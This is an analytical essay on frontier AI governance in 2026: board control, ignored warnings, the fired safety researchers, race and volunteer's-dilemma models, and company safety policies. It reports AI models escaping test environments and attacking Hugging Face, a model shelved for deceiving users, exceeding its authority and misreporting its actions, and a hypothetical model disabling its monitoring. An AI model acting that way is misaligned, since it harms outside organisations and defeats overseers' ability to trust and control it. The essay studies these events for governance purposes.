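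Altman had had similar support in 2023, but Huang also had President Donald Trump's backing. "I spoke to them," Trump said of the directors. "And I convinced them." *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump feared harm to the stock market and the possibility that a Chinese firm might hire Huang. Trump also had money at stake, having disclosed Nvidia holdings worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. His officials spent a weekend planning Huang's return and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. *Nvidia's one-man board* (Basu, 2026) ranks the episode among the most extraordinary presidential interventions in corporate history.

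Trump likes to take credit, so his word alone doesn't prove that he changed the outcome. The directors' stated reason was that they had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour. But Nvidia also said that the board's confidence about national security rested on input from senior levels of the US government. The same government was campaigning for the result, so relying on its input was not a real check on whether a risk existed.

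The directors kept some of what they had gained. Jones remained chair and the investigation continued. The export committee has only independent members, and Nvidia began looking for a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee. A board may find it easier to build checks around a dominant leader than to replace him, and the checks may matter more. The Business Times' headline *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026) is fair about who runs the company but a little harsh about the rest.

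Both boards had clear legal authority, and both reversed themselves within two weeks. These are only two cases, and they are well remembered because the leader returned. Boards often remove less famous chief executives. The lesson probably applies only to leaders whom staff and investors consider irreplaceable, but several frontier company leaders are in that position.

### The warnings at OpenAI

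Dismissing a chief executive is a last resort, and it usually matters more whether a company acts on warnings from lower-ranking staff. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), published on 29 September, describes a case where the company did not. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked organisations including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

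The OpenAI employees told the newspaper that the company added no safeguards after their warning. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), staff also said that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns. He accepted that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

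Reporters saw the emails, so the warning is well established. It is less clear whether heeding it would have prevented the attacks. Better monitoring might have caught the models early, or it might have missed them, since people often complain about monitoring in general terms without foreseeing the specific way an accident later happens. The executives' reported answer is damaging even without hindsight, because they cited a deadline and did not claim that the monitoring was adequate.

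Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Staff took these concerns, which were mostly about keeping the company's secrets from outsiders, including foreign governments, to top leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. If this account is right, the board knew about security concerns in general, but the account doesn't establish that it knew about the monitoring emails.

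Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, wants new management and wants the board to be liable if it does nothing, as he assumes it will. The foundation can replace the company's directors, and the directors can replace its managers, so the legal means to change management already exist. The events of 2023 are a good reason to doubt that anyone will use them.

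### Three dismissed researchers

Days after that article appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

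OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company has not published the details.

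The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving specifics, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes him as saying, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He called the dismissals a pretext.

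Wang's case concerns an executive's email account. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had access to the account for recruiting. When she no longer needed that access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its written policies, and the researchers may have been doing what everyone around them did. Their letter leans towards this reading. They argue that the company was making up its rules for outside investigations as it went along, and that if people can now be dismissed for what was normal conduct last month, nobody knows what is allowed. If that is what happened, staff could become more cautious about expressing dissent even if nobody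 meant to punish it. Without details from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether both accounts are true or one side is wrong.

The researchers addressed their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a company's premises, systems and staff. They also asked it to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to protect open discussion with outside researchers. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns.

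Employees will judge that assurance partly by what happens to the next person who raises a concern. They have some power as a group. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than sending an executive an awkward email, and the executive can learn something new only from the email.

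### Advice, deadlines and signatures

Responsibility can be lost as a decision passes from one person to the next, even in a company where nobody fears for their job. Suppose a tester finds that a new model tries to switch off its monitoring in 3 of 1,000 trials. She asks for two more weeks to investigate. Her manager, whose job is to meet the launch date, gives her three days. She finds nothing more, and writes that the behaviour is rare and that she doesn't understand it. Whoever writes the summary for executives mentions only that it is rare. The chief executive approves the release based on that summary, and the board hears that the model has passed its safety review.

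The tester, the manager, the chief executive and the directors together released a model that one of them had said she didn't understand. If it later breaks into a hospital's computers, the tester can truthfully say that she gave a warning, the manager that he allowed extra days, the chief executive that he followed the advice he received, and the directors that they had an assurance from management.

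The OpenAI emails describe a cruder case in which, by the employees' account, an undiluted warning reached people near the top of the company who could have acted on it. Diffuse responsibility explains that poorly. It better fits the daily division of labour, in which a chief executive who leaves security to others may honestly know little about a lapse, though he still chose whom to leave it to and how much they should care about the schedule.

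One remedy is to give the whole decision to one person and make sure everybody knows who it is. A single executive can act on a warning the same day, without waiting for a committee to meet. Zuckerberg could cancel a release immediately, at great expense, and his special voting shares would prevent investors from dismissing him for it. A chief executive with a nervous board and no such shares might hesitate. Concentrated control also makes blame easier to assign, since everyone would know who made the final decision at Meta.

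An executive who can stop a release in an afternoon can approve one just as quickly. Knowing who made a decision creates accountability only if someone can impose consequences on that person, and Zuckerberg's and Musk's votes prevent this inside their companies. The need for speed is a much better reason to let one person stop a release than to let one person approve it. A company could let one senior safety officer halt a release alone, but require that officer, the chief executive and a board committee all to agree before it goes ahead. A false alarm would then delay a release by a few weeks, which is a long time in this industry but much less harmful than a serious accident.

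OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release but has no say over when the company starts one. The committee is organizationally distant from the people who run the tests, and it can act only if someone is still willing to send it a warning.

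## Why companies race when they would rather all slow down

A chief executive with full power to stop a release may still let it go ahead, because a rival would release a similar AI system anyway. A simple model with two companies shows how both can end up racing even though they would prefer a slower pace.

Each company chooses either to race or to slow down. They compete for the profits of leading the market, worth V. If they make the same choice, they split the profits, but a company that races alone takes them all. Each racing company adds a risk r of a disaster in which every company loses D, whoever caused it.

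Let V be 100, D 200 and r 0.1. Each company that races then lowers both companies' expected payoffs by 20 (0.1 × 200). If both slow down, they get 50 each. If both race, they still split the prize, but each loses 40 to the combined risk and ends up with 10. A company that races alone gets 100 − 20 = 80. Its slower rival gets −20, because it wins nothing and bears the same risk.

Racing leaves a company 30 better off whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if the rival goes slow, and 10 instead of −20 if the rival races. Racing adds V/2 to a company's payoff and subtracts rD, so a company does better by racing whenever rD is less than V/2. Both companies therefore race and get 10 each, although they would get 50 each if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

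With this prize and this cost of disaster, the incentive to race disappears once r passes 0.25:

| Result for one company | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 80 | 40 |
| It slows down alone | −20 | −60 |
| Both race | 10 | −70 |

At r = 0.3, each company does better by slowing down regardless of what its rival does, so neither needs a treaty or a law to make it slow down. Companies that would rather all slow down still race when the danger is serious but moderate.

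### Outsiders and optimists

D covers only what the company itself would lose. Suppose a disaster would also cost everyone else 10,000. At r = 0.1, a company that races imposes an expected loss of 1,000 on outsiders for a net gain of 30, and the 1,000 doesn't enter its calculation. If a court would make it pay 400 of that 10,000, its own loss from a disaster it caused would rise to 600. Racing would then bring an expected loss of 60 and a gain of 50, so the company would slow down.

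This remedy has a limit. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while at OpenAI.

The model understates the case for racing because it leaves out whatever the public gains from getting better AI sooner. If speed brings a cancer drug forward by two years, some extra risk might be worth taking. The model shows that companies weigh the wrong downsides, but not that they always go too fast.

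Nobody knows the true value of r, and companies disagree about it. Suppose one puts it at 0.3 and the other at 0.1. The first slows down and the second races alone. By staying out, the cautious company still halves the total risk. But in a market of ten companies, one optimist is enough to keep development going at full speed. If all ten make honest errors in estimating r, the lowest estimate is probably too low, so the company keenest to race is also the one most likely to have underestimated the risk.

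### When assurance would be enough

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company's best choice is still to race even if it learns that its rival will slow down, because racing alone yields 80 and slowing together yields 50. An executive in that position who says "we would slow down if the others did" can mean, at most, that he would sign an agreement with penalties.

He could mean it literally in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it were sure that the others would. The game becomes one if the second racing company adds no danger, because one reckless company is enough to cause the disaster. With r at 0.3, the danger when both race now lowers each company's payoff by only 60, so each ends up with −10 instead of −70. The other results stay the same. Each company then does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is slowing down (50 against 40) or racing (−10 against −60).

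The outcome then depends on how much the companies trust each other. A company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a five in six chance that its rival will too.

Askell and colleagues derive the general condition by weighting each result by its probability, and identify five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result if everyone cheats. If being first matters less in the assurance game, so that a lone racer wins only 60 of the prize and its slower rival keeps 40, racing alone yields 0 and slowing alone yields −20. The confidence a company needs that its rival will slow down then falls from 83% to 17%.

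Much depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage may be small in AI, because latecomers can build on the leader's research, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Leads have been short in recent years. A lead of two or three months may be worth little, but close competitors also have more to gain from cutting corners, since a small gain in speed can change who is ahead.

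Repetition also helps sustain a truce, because AI companies release new models every few months and a company that breaks the truce has to face the same rival again. In the original dilemma, it would get 80 once and then 10 in every later round, because its rival would race as well. A company that keeps the truce gets 50 every time, which is better as long as it values each round at least three-sevenths (43%) as much as the one before. This assumes that the rival notices the breach and that one round's lead isn't decisive. But a company can train a model for months without telling anyone, and it might also neglect safety by mistake, as Askell and colleagues point out.

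*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists practical ways for companies to build trust, such as testing one another's models, sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Antitrust law may deter companies from trying them. Felstead argues that joint work would also give each company a stake in the others' safety.

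It is unclear which game the frontier companies are playing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* frames the race as a prisoner's dilemma, based on a petition in which employees cited "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks is closer to an assurance game. The company argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, while common rules would let each lab decide knowing more clearly what its rivals had to do, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Meta may not want assurance at all, since ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

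The remedy depends on which game the companies are in. In an assurance game, inspectors would only need to confirm that everyone had slowed down, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments both "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier, which would cover either case.

### Racing to the precipice

An older model lets companies choose how careful to be, instead of only whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with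 probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The mathematics is shortest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, because the prize has value only if the AI works (s) and the team cares who built it only to the extent of its enmity (e). The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so it costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

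s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it risks less by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
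|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does. The exception to the effect of adding teams is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than carelessness does. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors. Overall, though, the risk is lower with fewer developers, which complicates the view that concentration is the main danger.

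A more surprising finding is that teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. When all teams know where everyone stands, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a team that wins with a narrow lead is dangerous.

This need not contradict Askell and colleagues, who think openness helps companies cooperate. They mean openness about intentions and precautions, while Armstrong and colleagues mean knowledge of how good each team is. A company could let inspectors check its safeguards without telling rivals what its next model can do. OpenAI did something riskier by this standard when it published how well its successive models predict text, to help establish a common measure of progress. A slowdown agreement would need some such measure, but rivals can also use the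 figures to see how close they are to OpenAI.

The percentages in the table are illustrations, and the model's biggest assumption is that the race has a finish line. AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race, as Askell and colleagues suggest, where they compete to stay ahead and nobody wins outright. A company that cuts corners in such a race gains a few months in the lead, which is less tempting than a permanent victory. But it will face the temptation again with the next AI system it builds.

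### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The companies' own safety policies contain the clearest written evidence that they think about rivals when they decide how careful to be.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

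Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It adds that this had not yet happened.

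The two lists differ substantially. For AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further and make models hard to misuse or steal, even for well-funded attackers.

Three further Anthropic commitments depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has the lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models can make such a case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic has the resources to adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort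 to keep up but doesn't promise to delay.

This is how a company would behave in an assurance game, where it cooperates once it is confident that the others will. It leaves out the case where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, which is much weaker than a commitment. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

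The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, introduced a clause that lets the company lower its safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but the conditions do provide some protection. If every company obeyed the last condition, safeguards couldn't spiral downwards, because no company could make its safeguards weaker than its rivals'.

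In February 2025, Google DeepMind called security against model theft "a collective-action problem" and argued that one company's security does much less good if others don't follow (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google once said that its own adoption of its safety framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer says this, but it still allows Google to consider what rivals do. If similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends if this at least matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI's conditions are stricter because they require it to do better than the rival and to tell the public.

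The argument that another company adds little risk is sound for some dangers. If a free model already explains how to make a poison, a second explanation does little extra harm. The argument is much less convincing for accidents. If a second company's AI agents escape from a test and attack a hospital, they add to whatever damage the first company's agents did.

These clauses show that all three companies expect to face a choice about whether to lower a safeguard because of a rival, and that none wants to promise in advance to keep its safeguards if its rivals lower theirs. They don't show that any company has lowered a safeguard for this reason.

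### Pressure to release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, followed it with two smaller models later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls the pace "breakneck". Faster releases leave less time for testing, and in April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The executives who answered warnings about monitoring by citing the release schedule were under the same kind of pressure.

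Rivals are only one possible source of the pressure to release models, since OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public. The safety clauses explicitly mention other developers, so they are better evidence of racing than the release dates.

### When companies held back

Competition still leaves companies some room to hold back a model that is ready to sell, as OpenAI did in September 2026. On the 28th, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested staying within its authority and reporting what it had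 done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

The decision was a real sacrifice, because OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But the loss was limited, and OpenAI kept its competitive position. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so customers still had an up-to-date product, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

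The Chinese company Moonshot held back in a different way. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on that test. The precaution makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove many safeguards added after training.

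Customers probably explain much of OpenAI's decision to shelve the model, which was partly ordinary quality control. Someone who uses an AI agent to write software doesn't want one that changes files without permission and then lies about it. Askell and colleagues argue that buyers generally can't judge how safe an AI system is, which weakens market pressure for safety, but buyers would soon discover these faults themselves.

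Reputational and legal risks also favored the decision. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face only that summer, and a second incident would have looked far worse, especially to investors considering its shares. Victims might sue, and the government had shown with Anthropic in June that it could force a model offline. There is no good evidence on how much these risks influenced the people who made the decision.

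Customers explain Moonshot's choice less well, since the people most at risk from a hacking tool are outsiders who have never used Kimi. Some paying users, such as security firms, would have preferred the more capable version. Moonshot may have wanted to reassure governments or foreign buyers, or its staff may have thought it wrong to publish such a tool. The company gave up so little that any of these motives would have been enough.

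All three pressures fit the two-company model, because lost customers, a damaged reputation and lawsuits are part of D. They make racing less attractive even to a company that cares only about its own interests. Restraint that hurt a company badly and benefited only outsiders would be harder to explain.

OpenAI came closest to this in the summer. In early August it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company also stopped training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and delayed Astra's launch by some weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring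 required about 20% more computing power. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI paused without waiting for Anthropic, its main rival. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman later said that pacing would be "well worth" its cost. Generosity may have played a part, but OpenAI's own models had also just broken into other companies, which would raise anyone's estimate of r. Anthropic had not reached the same conclusion about its models in August, and it kept going.

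## How each actor leaves the decision to another

OpenAI temporarily slowed down in August 2026, while Anthropic did not. By the end of September, the heads of both companies had said publicly that the whole industry should slow down and had asked others to help arrange it. Over eight weeks, people who build frontier models made this request to the US government, their competitors and the United Nations.

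### From Washington to the Security Council

Employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, shortly after the Hugging Face attack became public. They thought their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI progress. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

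The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than Nolan reported. The "employees" who signed include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so several of the people asking for help could have changed their own companies' plans. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, and he thought they wanted the option of one.

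The labs could have started on part of this themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI was gloomier, writing that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack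 had happened to it.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

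Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Everything else in the plan depends on somebody outside the company.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right", though he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

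An endorsement like this is easy to make, and none of the three included a date or a speed. The companies were somewhat better prepared than the posts suggest, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. But the details were still missing weeks later. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked of governments and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

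On 23 September Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

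The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies. He promised to make the subject central to the G20's discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, turned the executives down. He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to constrain it with new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology and urged them all to promote open-source models.

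The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution. The Council therefore could not impose what the executives were asking for without the consent of the government that their employees had petitioned in July.

| Actor | What it wanted | Whom it asked | What it could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Tools for pacing | US government | Start designing the tools |
| Anthropic | Evaluators, common standards, limits on speed | Rivals and governments | Admit evaluators, delay its own models |
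| OpenAI | National and international safeguards | US government, Security Council | Admit evaluators, delay its own models |
| SpaceX | A slower pace | Nobody in particular | Delay its own models, since Musk controls the votes |
| Google DeepMind | Something like Amodei's plan | Nobody in particular | Delay its own models, if Google's management agrees |
| US government | No new global governance | Other countries | Restrict American models, pay for research on verification |
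| Britain | One set of global standards | The G20 | Set conditions for models sold in Britain |
| China | Free choice of technology, more open models | Other countries | Restrict Chinese models |

Unlike the others, Kratsios said that nobody should slow AI down, rather than that somebody else should. That is a decision, and voters who dislike it know whom to blame. Miliband's answer is a better example of deferral, because he accepted that the danger was real but left the response to another forum and another year. In fairness to him, Britain has no frontier company on the scale of the American ones, and a developer that disliked British conditions could sell elsewhere.

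### What bystanders do

Social psychologists have studied why people who all think somebody should act may each fail to. John Darley and Bibb Latané reported the classic experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One participant, in fact a recorded voice, said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Some students thought they were alone with the victim on the line, some thought one other person was listening, and some thought four others were.

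Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The rate was 62% with one other listener and 31% with four. Darley and Latané attributed the drop to diffusion of responsibility. Each student could assume that someone else was already getting help, and would bear only a share of the blame if nobody did. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. By analogy, an executive can be sincerely frightened of AI and still leave the problem to somebody else.

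By the same figures, a victim is almost exactly as likely to get help with five listeners as with one, even though each of the five is much less likely to help. If each is 31% likely to help and none can hear what the others do, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%.

In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues reported more encouraging results from outside the laboratory. They examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and the English city of Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present.

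The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Darley and Latané measured whether a given person helps, while Philpot and colleagues' headline figure is how often anybody does. Unlike Darley and Latané's participants, people in a street can also see one another, so they know when nobody has stepped in yet and can join someone who has. Frontier companies are in between, because they can read each other's essays and safety policies but can't see a rival's training runs.

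### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the bystanders' problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of N people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is less than b. Acting therefore guarantees a payoff of b − c, while waiting yields b if somebody else acts and nothing otherwise.

Suppose everyone reasons in the same way, and let q be the chance that any one person stays passive. The other N − 1 people all stay passive with probability q^(N−1), so waiting is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If waiting were worth more than acting, everyone would wait, and if it were worth less, everyone would act. Neither is stable, since a person who expects everyone else to wait should act, and one who expects the others to act should wait. The stable point is where the two options are worth the same:

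b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q^(N−1) = c/b

The chance that nobody acts is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit to each person, this chance is about 6% for two people and 18% for five, and it approaches 25% as the group grows.

| People who could help | Each helps, experiment | At least one helps, experiment | Each helps, model | At least one helps, model |
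|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% | 75% | 94% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% | 29% | 82% |

The experimental chances that at least one person helps are calculated by assuming that the listeners acted independently. The model's fit at five people is partly luck, because I used a ratio of a quarter as an example rather than a measured cost.

 Nobody measured what getting up to fetch help cost the students.

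The game also has a more orderly solution, in which everyone knows that one particular person will act. That person then has a reason to act, and the rest can safely wait. Lifeguards solve the problem this way on beaches. Naming a responsible party in advance would do the same for AI, if one party's action is enough.

### When one actor is enough

The volunteer's dilemma fits both raising an alarm and setting a precedent, because one actor is often enough to do either. If a company finds that its models can escape from a test, a single public report warns everybody. Similarly, the first company to let outsiders inspect its work shows the others that the burden is bearable.

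One company is enough to raise an alarm, but a slowdown needs nearly all the leading developers. Suppose there are five companies and each is 80% likely to do its part, independently of the others. The chance that at least one raises an alarm is more than 99.9%, but the chance that all five slow down is only about 33%.

The two situations also call for opposite responses to doubt about whether others will act. Suppose that acting sets a company back by a quarter of what it would gain from success. It should then raise an alarm unless it is at least 75% sure that somebody else will. If a slowdown works only when all five companies take part, it should join only if it sees more than a 25% chance that the other four will. An executive who believes that his rivals will do nothing therefore has good reason both to avoid slowing down alone and to publish his safety findings and let inspectors in.

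This separates honest deferral from evasion fairly well. Amodei is probably right that limiting the industry's speed needs other companies and governments. But a company that waited for a treaty before reporting its own accidents would be making an excuse.

The requirement for "nearly all" is a simplification, though. In the race model, a company that slows down alone still removes its own share of the danger. It can also make a conditional offer, such as a promise to delay its next model by two months if four named rivals do the same. The company gives up almost nothing if they refuse, and the rivals have to answer. The September endorsements fell well short of such an offer.

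The US government is in a stronger position than any company because it could bind all the leading American developers at once. That summer, besides the June order against Anthropic, officials had already made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Nolan. The serious argument against the US acting alone is competition from China.

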